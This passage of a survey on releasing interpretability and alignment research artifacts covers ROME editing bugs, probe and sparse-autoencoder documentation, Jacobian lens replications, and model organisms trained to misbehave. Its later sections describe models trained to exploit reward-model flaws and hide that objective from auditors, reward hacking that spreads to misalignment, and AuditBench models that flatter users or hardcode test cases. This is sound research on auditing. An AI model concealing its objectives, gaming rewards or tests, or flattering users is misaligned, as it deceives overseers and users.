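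*CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing models' moral judgements, uses ROME through EasyEdit on GPT-2 XL. In such a paper, "ROME" could refer to different computations depending on when the researchers installed EasyEdit. The *CounterMoral* researchers also tried another method, MEND, and attributed its unexpected performance problems to a likely implementation error in EasyEdit.

As of August 2026, the README of the original repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, did not mention the correction. That repository had 778 GitHub stars, while the software index entry Ecosyste.ms' *Rebuilding ROME* lists 11 for the corrected one. Stars are a poor measure of use, particularly since EasyEdit users need neither repository, but newcomers are more likely to find the uncorrected code.

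Comparisons between methods can be distorted when some papers use the original ROME code and others use r-ROME. Suppose a new method scores 70 after 5,000 sequential edits on GPT-J. It would beat the original ROME code by more than 12 points but lose to r-ROME by 10. If a paper calls its baseline only "ROME", readers can't tell which version it is.

### What an edit release should contain

Meng and colleagues' release was good by the standards described earlier. It included the code, settings files, the dataset and a demonstration notebook, and its evaluation script saved a separate result for every edit. Other researchers could find the fault because the code was public. With only the paper, they would have implemented the correct equation, seen no collapse on the same facts, and been unable to explain the difference. They also needed the equation to know what the code was supposed to compute.

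The ROME case suggests the following contents for an edit release:

| Item | What to include | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The exact version that made the edits, with library versions | The code may not match the equation |
| Base model | Name, revision, precision and tokeniser settings | A start marker can decide whether an edit collapses the model |
| Location | The layer and matrix edited, and the token that supplies the key | The same request produces a different update elsewhere |
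| Covariance statistics | C₀, plus the text sample and number of vectors behind it | C₀ affects both the direction and the size of the update |
| Prefixes | The texts themselves | The model generates them at random |
| Seeds and search settings | Random seeds, learning rate, number of steps, stopping rule | The search for v may end at a different vector |
| Edits | Every request, in the order applied | Each edit starts from the matrix left by the previous ones |
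| Result | The edited weights or their difference from the base | Readers can test the edit without redoing it |
| Side-effect tests | Prompts, scores and update norm for each edit | An average can hide a rare collapse |

The ROME paper shows why a release should include the prefixes. Its main text describes 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix describes 20, ten with 5 tokens and ten with 10. Meng and colleagues found that using more or longer prefixes hardly changed the average score, so the discrepancy probably matters little to their main result. Different prefixes could still change an individual edit, because the key vector k depends on them.

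Authors should also state which layer they edited, since readers can't always work it out. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL using causal tracing. They corrupted the subject of a prompt, then restored parts of the network to see which ones recovered the right answer. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the effect spans several consecutive layers and varies between prompts. *CounterMoral* skips the tracing and uses EasyEdit's default layer.

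The covariance statistics can be much larger than the edit. For the second feed-forward matrix in one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, C₀ has 28,672 rows and columns, or about 822 million numbers, and takes 3.3 GB at 4 bytes each, compared with 147 KB for the edit. If hosting C₀ is impractical, authors can publish the script and a list of the text samples, but readers will then have to run the model over those samples again.

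Readers who only want to use the edited model don't need C₀. For a long sequence of edits, authors can store each edit as a column vector and a row vector, which lets readers rebuild the model at any point, including just before a collapse. For that same Llama matrix, these pairs take less space than the full difference until the sequence reaches about 6,400 edits. Publishing the result also avoids small differences between machines, since EasyEdit's maintainers warn that results may vary slightly with the GPU and the version of the software library that runs the model.

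Researchers can catch a mismatch between code and equation like ROME's before release by multiplying the edited matrix by the averaged key and checking that the result equals v up to rounding error. With the original code, the two would have differed even on ordinary edits, since k and k° are rarely identical. In the toy case, the shift would have been a hundred times too large. The script also prints the denominator of every edit, so researchers could find the dangerous edits in a saved log.

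This check can confirm that the code follows the equation, but side-effect tests are needed to see whether the edit leaves the rest of the model intact. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text takes little compute and immediately reveals a collapse. Tests on neighbouring subjects are better than tests on random facts for finding smaller errors. On an older benchmark of random facts, Meng and colleagues measured 24.2% accuracy both before and after ROME edits, and concluded that the test was not sensitive to damage. People can also notice a loss of quality that automatic scores miss. Fifteen volunteers found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited by a form of fine-tuning, although the automatic fluency scores were nearly equal.

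The tests should cover the ways people will use the model. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that models edited with methods of this kind can fail to recall the new fact when following a user's instructions. If authors claim that an edit holds in conversation, they should release conversational prompts and the model's answers. The same applies when researchers use ROME to remove knowledge from a model, but they should also test whether the knowledge can return.

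## Releasing probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Software will apply a probe or steering vector to any activation of the right length, so a reader who takes the activation from the wrong layer or scales it differently than the paper did gets no error message. The probe returns a plausible but wrong score, and the reader may conclude that the paper was mistaken. Authors can prevent most of these errors by publishing about a page of details with the file.

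### How a correct probe raises a false alarm

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe. They subtract each coordinate's mean over the training data and divide by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate the fit. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with means μ = (4, 1) and standard deviations s = (2, 1). Say the fitted probe has weights w = (1, −1) and bias b = −0.5, and a score above 0 means "deceptive".

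A benign answer produces the activation (4, 2). Standardising turns it into (0, 1), and the score is

1 × 0 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = −1.5,

so the probe correctly lets it pass. A reader who has the weights and bias but not the means and deviations will use the raw activation:

1 × 4 − 1 × 2 − 0.5 = +1.5.

After the function σ, these scores become 0.18 and 0.82, so the benign answer now looks probably deceptive.

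The authors can avoid this by folding the scaling into the probe. The original score is w·(h − μ)/s + b, so they divide each weight by its deviation and move the means into the bias:

w′ = (1/2, −1/1) = (0.5, −1)
b′ = −0.5 − (0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1) = −1.5.

On the raw activation this gives 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 2 − 1.5 = −1.5, as it should. The authors can safely publish the folded probe without the means and standard deviations, but they should state that they folded it. Otherwise, a reader who learns from the paper that the activations were standardised may standardise them again and get −2.5.

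In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released a large set of sparse autoencoders from Google. During training, they scaled the activations by a fixed number and subtracted a bias before encoding. Before release, they folded both steps into the parameters so that users can feed in raw activations. A feature in these autoencoders is active only if its value exceeds a learned threshold, so the thresholds need rescaling too. If training divided the activations by c, one solution is to multiply the biases and thresholds by c and leave the weight matrices unchanged. If c is above 1 and the thresholds aren't rescaled, too many features will be active.

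### Other details that change the result

"Layer 12" is ambiguous because papers number layers differently. McDougall and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a study of probes for truth, Jayabahu (2026) calls the last of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers "layer 32". Authors also need to say exactly where in the layer they read the activations. Gemma Scope 2 has autoencoders for three places: the attention heads' outputs before the final linear step, the feed-forward block's output after normalisation, and the residual stream (the running total to which every block adds) after the feed-forward block. Activations from the last two have the same length, so code that confuses them runs without an error message.

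The token position depends on the chat template, which wraps each message in markers that show whose turn it is. Jayabahu points out that the markers before the assistant's reply take up several tokens in Llama models and fewer in Gemma models, so "the third token from the end" refers to different kinds of token in the two families. "The last token of the user's message" is a better description.

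Precision matters most when activations are large. The common bfloat16 format can store only even numbers between 256 and 512, so 301 becomes 300 or 302.

Many papers report only the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, authors may never have chosen one. But anyone who wants to use the probe as a detector needs a threshold and the share of honest answers the probe would flag at that threshold.

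A steering vector's strength α means little unless the reader knows the vector's length. Jayabahu gives strengths as multiples of the median activation length, which makes them easier to compare between models. Length also matters when researchers remove a direction d from an activation h with the formula h − (h·d)d, which is correct only if d has length 1. If d has length 2, the formula subtracts four times the component of h along d, leaving −3 times the original component instead of zero.

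A direction that works well as a probe may steer badly. In one of Jayabahu's tests, the direction from the better truth probe moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while the direction from the worse probe moved it between 16% and 93%. Authors should therefore state whether they tested a direction for probing, steering or both.

| Item | What to include | What can go wrong without it |
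|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, revision and any adapter | The file runs on a model with different activations |
| Layer and reading point | Counting convention and exact place in the layer | Neighbouring places give vectors of equal length |
| Token position | Position relative to the message, or how to average over tokens | The probe reads a formatting marker |
| Chat template | The full formatted prompt, including any system prompt | The same question gives different activations |
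| Precision | Number format of the model and of the file | Large values round differently |
| Normalisation | Means and deviations, or a statement that they are folded in | False alarms, as in the example |
| Threshold | Value, and false-alarm rate on honest text | Readers get different yes-or-no answers from equal scores |
| Training data | Texts, labels and how the authors assigned them | Nobody can tell what else the labels track |
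| Held-out scores | Score and label for every test example | Readers can't recompute the AUROC or its uncertainty |
| For steering vectors | Length, sign, strength, and the tokens that receive the vector | The push is too weak, too strong or backwards |
| Test case | One activation with its expected score | Readers can't tell whether they have loaded the file correctly |
| Licence | Terms for the file, separate from the model's | Others have to ask permission |

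### A truth probe that scored below chance

The training-data row matters even when a reader loads the probe correctly. Jayabahu cites very uneven results for deception probes. In a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. Two papers from 2026 report scores below chance. Taufeeque and colleagues found a mean of 0.376 across four models after further training that never targeted the probe, and Natarajan and colleagues found 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. Jayabahu shows that ambiguous labels can produce a score below chance, which may otherwise suggest that the model has learned to hide what it knows. He does not claim that ambiguous labels explain these particular failures.

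In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either, which he calls "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer will rank the trials backwards when scored against the true bit. Its AUROCs for the two interpretations always add up to 1 on these trials.

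Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial. A probe fitted to the final layer on ally trials alone had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still decodable. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. More importantly, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be decoding a retained copy of the prompt. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the versions he tested deceived reliably.

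A second experiment shows why releasing the original probe matters. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. The AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he refitted the probe on each variant's ally trials, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 when he used one fixed probe throughout. On one variant, both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. A reader who refits a missing probe could therefore get a very different result from the published one, even on an identical model. But the original probe is not always better. On the task with an inferred bit, fixed probes fell as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000.

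Jayabahu released the code and a file of aggregate results, from which readers can redraw the figures without a GPU. His reproducibility statement and limitations section list what is missing:

| Not distributed or not recorded | Check it rules out |
|---|---|
| Probe coefficients | Rescoring the fixed and refitted probes on new trials |
| Model weights and adapters | Testing whether the trained models lie on every rival trial |
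| Raw activations | Fitting another probe without running a model |
| Complete scores for individual trials | Recomputing the AUROCs |
| Exact test and class counts for each role | Putting confidence intervals on the main comparison |
| Exact training examples behind the saved probes | Refitting those probes on the same data |
| Model revisions and most library versions | Telling a failed reproduction from a change in software |
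| Which adapter two steering experiments used | Repeating those experiments on the same model |

Readers can still train new models and probes with the code, but if their results differ, they will struggle to find out why. The missing coefficients take only 16 KB per probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison between 0.080 and 0.986 needs no adapter, because the model was only prompted. The probes also used raw activations, so Jayabahu would not have had to fold any scaling into the coefficients.

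### Gemma Scope 2 and other large releases

Sparse autoencoders take much more compute to train than probes, so many researchers rely on ones that others have released. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has autoencoders at all three points where activations are read, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features. Four depths in each model have autoencoders in more widths, up to a million features. For the 27B model, whose activations have 5,376 numbers, an autoencoder with a million features has about 11 billion parameters, more than the 4B model has.

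The release also includes transcoders, which are trained to approximate a feed-forward block's output from its input using a few active features. Researchers use them to trace how one feature influences another. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of many blocks together. McDougall and colleagues published the weights under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows reuse with credit.

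Users need help choosing among so many files. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262,000 features and medium sparsity (30 to 60 active features per token) for most work, and the smaller transcoders for tracing circuits in large models. But the model page defines the "large" sparsity setting as 60 to 150 active features, while the announcement calls it "big" and defines it as 90 to 150, so anyone reporting a result should copy the exact figure from the autoencoder's configuration file.

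Even this careful release has mistakes in its documentation. One sentence on Google's page for the 4B instruction-tuned model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, describes the files as trained on the 270M pretrained model. The page's sample code loads layer 12 from a folder that, according to McDougall and colleagues, contains layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. They list layer 12 for the 270M model, so someone probably copied the text from that model's page. Users would notice these errors quickly because the file is missing or the vectors have the wrong length. Confusing a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version is harder to notice because the two models' activations have the same length.

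In 2026, Qwen released its own set of sparse autoencoders, Qwen-Scope. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a Qwen-Scope file from May 2026 whose name includes the reading point, base model, number of features (32,000) and sparsity. Google DeepMind has made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it hopes Gemma Scope 2 will be useful to others.

### What happens when others reuse them

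Most users load sparse autoencoders through SAELens, a Python library, or explore them on Neuronpedia, a website that shows which texts activate a feature and lets visitors steer models with it. The Neuronpedia team also runs SAELens. Version 6 of the library came with a migration guide for users of older versions, which is one reason to record the version used.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows how much reusing released weights depends on library support. It tests the claim in its title partly with the original Gemma Scope from 2024. The researchers loaded the autoencoders by name through SAELens, using versions that Google had marked as standard. Google had named no standard versions of the transcoders, and the SAELens release in use could not load them, so the researchers picked files by hand. The average number of active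 features in the chosen files varies from 70 to 115 across the first eleven layers. The researchers listed the path to every chosen file, so readers can load the same ones.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) has a similarly complete record. It gives the release and file path of each Gemma Scope autoencoder, the precision, the token position for its probes, and the versions of Python and the main libraries. It also reports that the researchers excluded the start marker.

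Documenting licences takes more work than one might expect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses transcoders from several groups and lists separate terms for each, as well as for the base models and datasets. For one set of cross-layer transcoders, the researchers give no licence and say only that they had the author's permission. They released their own transcoders under the MIT licence.

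*Transformer Key-Value Memories* and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* use released networks to test whether such networks find much that the model's own neurons don't. The second paper's subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". Without these releases, critics would have had to train their own networks, and a poor result could have been due to poor training.

### Tools first shown on closed models

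Companies often develop interpretability methods on closed models. They can still release the methods, and outsiders can try them on open-weight models. This tests whether the methods work on other models, but it can't confirm what a company found in its own.

Anthropic did this with attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model takes towards a particular output. Participants in its fellowship programme led work on an open-source library, circuit-tracer, and Neuronpedia provides an interface to it. The library first supported only selected models, but since version 0.3.1 it can work with any model in the Transformers library. Researchers have also had to replace parts of the method. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whereas *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds circuits in Qwen-3 models using publicly released transcoders that each cover one layer. Any difference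 from Anthropic's results could come from the model or the transcoders.

The Jacobian lens is a more recent example. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers use it to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later. They measure how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at position t′. Averaging over positions and prompts gives one matrix per layer:

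J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

The model's usual output step then turns the product J_ℓh into a ranking of words. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

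Anthropic released code for fitting and applying the Jacobian lens, and sets of test prompts, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The README for *jacobian-lens* says the repository is unmaintained and that "No model weights or text corpora are bundled". Outsiders therefore can't check the results on Claude, including the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally registers a blackmail test as fictional.

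Lenses can be fitted to other models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers fitted lenses for 36 open-weight models, the largest being Llama 70B. When Qwen answers the same question, its lens ranks "spiders" first. Each lens file is moderate in size. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers, the matrices hold about 360 million numbers, or 1.4 GB at 4 bytes each. Because the matrices are square, multiplying by the transpose by mistake produces a ranking of wrong words without raising an error.

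As of 7 July 2026, the hub page for the fitted lenses, also called *jacobian-lens*, did not give the model revisions, text corpus or precision. Others have documented their lenses better. One user included the fitting code on a page of the same name, and *jspace-lenses* stores the settings in each file. These records help because people have fitted the lens in quite different ways. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope 2, replicated it with two colleagues for *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic had asked him to write. A self-described beginner reported another attempt in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*.

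| Lens | Model | Text for fitting | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paper | Claude models | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens | Measures effects on the final layer |
| Nanda's review | Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 prompts of 128 tokens | Measures effects on the next-to-last layer; skips the first four tokens |
| *jspace-lenses* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 prompts | Estimates the matrices from 32 projections |
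| Page with fitting code | Several models | 100 WikiText prompts | Uses bfloat16 |
| *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* | GPT-2 small and medium | 30 sequences, later 150 | Skips the first 0, 16 or 32 positions |

Nanda's team found the lens easy to replicate. A coding agent with access to the paper did most of the work, although they advise checking its output. On Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, fitting with four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. They reproduced several of the findings, but the evidence that the model reasons in two steps was weaker on Qwen. In Claude, replacing an intermediate idea such as "France" changes the answer more than replacing the answer "Paris" itself, but on some Qwen prompts the two replacements had about the same effect.

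Other outsiders have had less success. According to *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the critic Hoel notes that Anthropic's code shows no clear division of open-weight models into the early, "workspace" and output layers that Anthropic describes in Claude. The failed replication on GPT-2 compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens, which applies the output step directly to an intermediate activation. The Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's next word at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead. Skipping the first 32 positions improved its median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, so a single unreported setting could change a result twentyfold, but the logit lens still did better.

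The GPT-2 result is weak evidence against the lens on larger models. GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and predicting the next words is a poor test of a tool for finding words the model doesn't output. The author did check the rewritten code carefully, and with J set to the identity matrix it matched the logit lens exactly, as it should.

A commenter on Nanda's review tested a ready-made lens as a detector. They took Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B and used it to look for cases in which a model organism silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies, a smaller advantage than the commenter had set in advance as the standard for success. On control examples with no hidden behaviour it scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance, although the interval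 they give, 0.532 to 0.659, lies above 0.5. (The Model Organism Lottery study, covered in the next section, also uses the Jacobian lens.)

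## Releasing models trained to misbehave

To test a probe, a lens or any other auditing tool, a researcher needs a model with a known hidden behaviour. Ordinary models don't come with one, but model organisms do, because researchers trained the behaviour into them.

Sharing a model trained to misbehave lets several groups test their tools on the same target. Anyone with the weights can also run an automated audit hundreds of times, whereas a team of people can audit the model blind only once, since afterwards they know its hidden behavior.

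### Rebuilding Anthropic's auditing-game model

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude Haiku model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. According to the Haiku model's training documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, so it adds chocolate where it doesn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. Outsiders could not try their own tools on the model because Anthropic had not released it.

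In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a version that anyone can download. They rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three stages:

1. They trained the model on Anthropic's synthetic documents, which describe 52 reward-model biases. (The same post later counts 51.)
2. They sampled several answers to each prompt and counted the biases that each answer exploited. Then they trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
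3. They had Claude interrogate the model in many different ways, and used DPO again to make it prefer answers that concealed the objective to answers that confessed it.

The release includes the training data and a separate adapter for each stage, so other researchers can compare the model before and after it learned to conceal its objective.

Two central properties of the original carried over. Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of the second stage, but the finished model exploited those too. This suggests it learned a general objective and not just a list of habits, although it had read about all the biases in the first stage. After the third stage, the model almost never confessed under automated interrogation, even when the interrogator knew the secret.

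Other results did not match:

| | Anthropic's original | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Second stage | Fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning | DPO only |
| Reveals the biases when asked to write the user's next message | 1.2% of samples | Almost never |
| Reveals the biases when continuing a third-person text about "the assistant" | 11.4% of samples | Almost never |
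| Favours a newly described preference more if a reward model is said to hold it | Gap grows by 11 points over training | Small increase, within the margin of error |
| Blind audit by human teams | Three of four succeeded | None held |

The cause of these differences is unclear because the team changed several things at once. They used another base model and dropped a tag that Anthropic had put before each document. They also used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, which needs complex software with little open-source support. The training method clearly matters, because when the team fine-tuned on the best answers instead of using DPO, the model exploited the five held-out biases less than it had after the first stage. They suspect that imperfect filtering of the training data caused this.

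Rebuilding the model confirmed that Anthropic's documents and a similar procedure can produce a concealed objective in another model, but it didn't confirm what Anthropic's teams found inside Claude. Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Llama that is active both where the model exploits a bias and on the training documents, but outsiders can't check whether Claude has a similar feature. The team also doesn't know whether the feature would have helped human auditors, because they didn't run an auditing game.

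### A rebuild with mixed results

Another Anthropic study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, reported that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also become misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and got a less clear result. Olmo's intermediate checkpoints let them start from a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant.

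The cheating was easy to reproduce. All four models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the cheats and included a request not to use them. When the models had instead been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats, only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

The misalignment was much less consistent. One run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but gave misaligned answers only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time on three others. Its control, trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, also became slightly more misaligned, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from cheating. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model.

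Golechha and colleagues don't have Claude's weights or know the details of Anthropic's training. They also rewrote some of the scoring instructions, because these were specific to Claude or led to confused answers being scored as misaligned. The different results could therefore come from the models, the training or the scoring, so they neither confirm nor refute what Anthropic reported about Claude. The team released its code, some of the checkpoints and the models' transcripts so that the next group won't face the same uncertainty about the team's work.

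### AuditBench

A single organism can show whether a tool finds one behaviour planted in one way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a suite of models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

To plant each behaviour, the team trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary conversations. It trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents reporting that a fictional model, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, behaves this way. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. The transcript-trained models did so on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on about 51%, according to the March 2026 announcement of AuditBench.

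The team then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. They used ordinary fine-tuning on conversations with the confessions edited out, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. KTO reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession gives 56 models.

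Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data, the code that generated them, and an automated investigator with its evaluation framework. They also released versions built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. (The announcement calls it Qwen3-32B, so a reader who relied on that page would look for the wrong base model.)

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continues as plain text, outside its role as an assistant.

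For anyone releasing a model organism, the main lesson is that a tool's success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with ordinary training against confession, but in only 22.2% for transcript-trained models with KTO. Compared with chat alone, tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group but slightly lowered it on the models trained with KTO. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tests new methods on the suite, reports a similar split. Its method for analysing weight differences works well on document-trained models but stays near the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

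A tool can also find good evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features in this model related to the format of competitive-programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding.

### What later users of AuditBench found

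*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new auditing method on the Qwen versions. The method fine-tunes a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small, random share of the adapter's parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't.

Before running this test, they checked whether 13 of the organisms behaved as described, using two criteria set in advance. An organism had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the base model, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven passed, and the six that failed include the organisms for flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia. The new method then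 distinguished all seven that passed from the base model, most clearly when it updated 10% to 20% of the adapter.

The check doesn't contradict the AuditBench paper, whose main results concern the Llama models, and different prompts might have produced different pass rates. But without the check, Kane and colleagues might have blamed their method for failing to find behaviours that were barely present.

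Others found that some model organisms reveal their hidden behaviour when prompted about something else. Arcadia Alignment's informal research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examines 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models, sampled with prompts that didn't mention PRISM-4. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus anyway. For instance, when asked what inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model answered that it was the PRISM-4 language model. In a sample of 300 completions that mentioned either name, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all completions described the hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

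This makes the organisms a poor stand-in for a model that hides something well, because a tool can succeed by finding stray training text. A commenter on the note said that a tool built to find such text led an automated auditor to the right behaviour in 73% of cases on AuditBench, more than any other tool tested. That figure comes from a manuscript still in preparation.

Arcadia Alignment also argues that training damaged the organisms in unrelated ways. The Qwen model that defers to users formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, versus 100% for the base model. An AuditBench author replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a new chat template, and had not used them for much. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, since a model trained to be flattering or poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less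 well. Neither commenter disputed the leak rate, which is the more serious finding.

Model organisms may also be unsuitable for testing lie detectors. A lie detector can only work if the model believes something that its answer contradicts, and a model organism may have learned to produce certain words without any such belief. *Did you lie? (2026)* surveys seven families of open-weight organisms and finds limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. Its researchers trained new organisms for their tests, adapting designs from AuditBench.

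### Better organisms for emergent misalignment

The first open-weight model organisms for emergent misalignment rarely misbehaved. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on insecure code. Their most misaligned open-weight model, based on Qwen-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. A researcher who wanted 200 misaligned answers would have needed more than 3,000 samples, and would have had to separate the misaligned answers from a much larger number of incoherent ones.

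In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with three datasets of harmful advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

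| Organism | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder-32B, insecure code | 6% | 67% |
| Qwen 32B, harmful advice | 18% to 39% | Over 99% |
| Qwen 14B, harmful advice, all weights trained | Up to 36% | Over 98% |
| Qwen 14B, harmful advice, one rank-one adapter | 9.5% to 21.5% | Over 99.5% |
| Llama 1B, harmful advice | Up to 9% | 95% |

The effect appeared in all nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though Gemma models were harder to misalign. The rank-one adapter is especially useful for interpretability because it changes a single matrix in one of the model's 48 layers, so researchers looking for the mechanism know where the change is.

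The team released all the code, datasets and fine-tuned models. At first, the datasets were in plain text. One commenter warned that web crawlers might collect them for training other models, and another suggested encrypting the files and putting the password in the README. The team did so and began work on a tool to help others do the same.

One reader questioned whether the new models show the same phenomenon, arguing that bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is. Turner and colleagues replied that a model which learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then suggests murdering a husband has generalised a long way. The disagreement is mostly about what "broad" means, but it affects what the model organisms can be used to represent. The new models misbehave more often, which makes them easier to study, but this is partly because their training data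 is more like the test.

Models fine-tuned on harmless data can score as misaligned about as often as the original organism. Hicsonmez and colleagues fine-tuned models on two datasets without malicious content, one about aesthetic preferences and the other about scatological ones. On a similar test, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned for the first dataset and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) for the second. A rate of 6% after training on insecure code is therefore weak evidence by itself that the insecurity of the code matters. The improved organisms on Qwen 32B score well above that level, but the one on Llama 1B is not far above it.

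The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions asked. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit? (2026)* tests medical, finance and sports model organisms on 168 prompts outside their training topics and finds 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of answers misaligned, respectively. Readers can compare these rates with another paper's only if both papers publish their prompts and scoring rules.

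### The Model Organism Lottery

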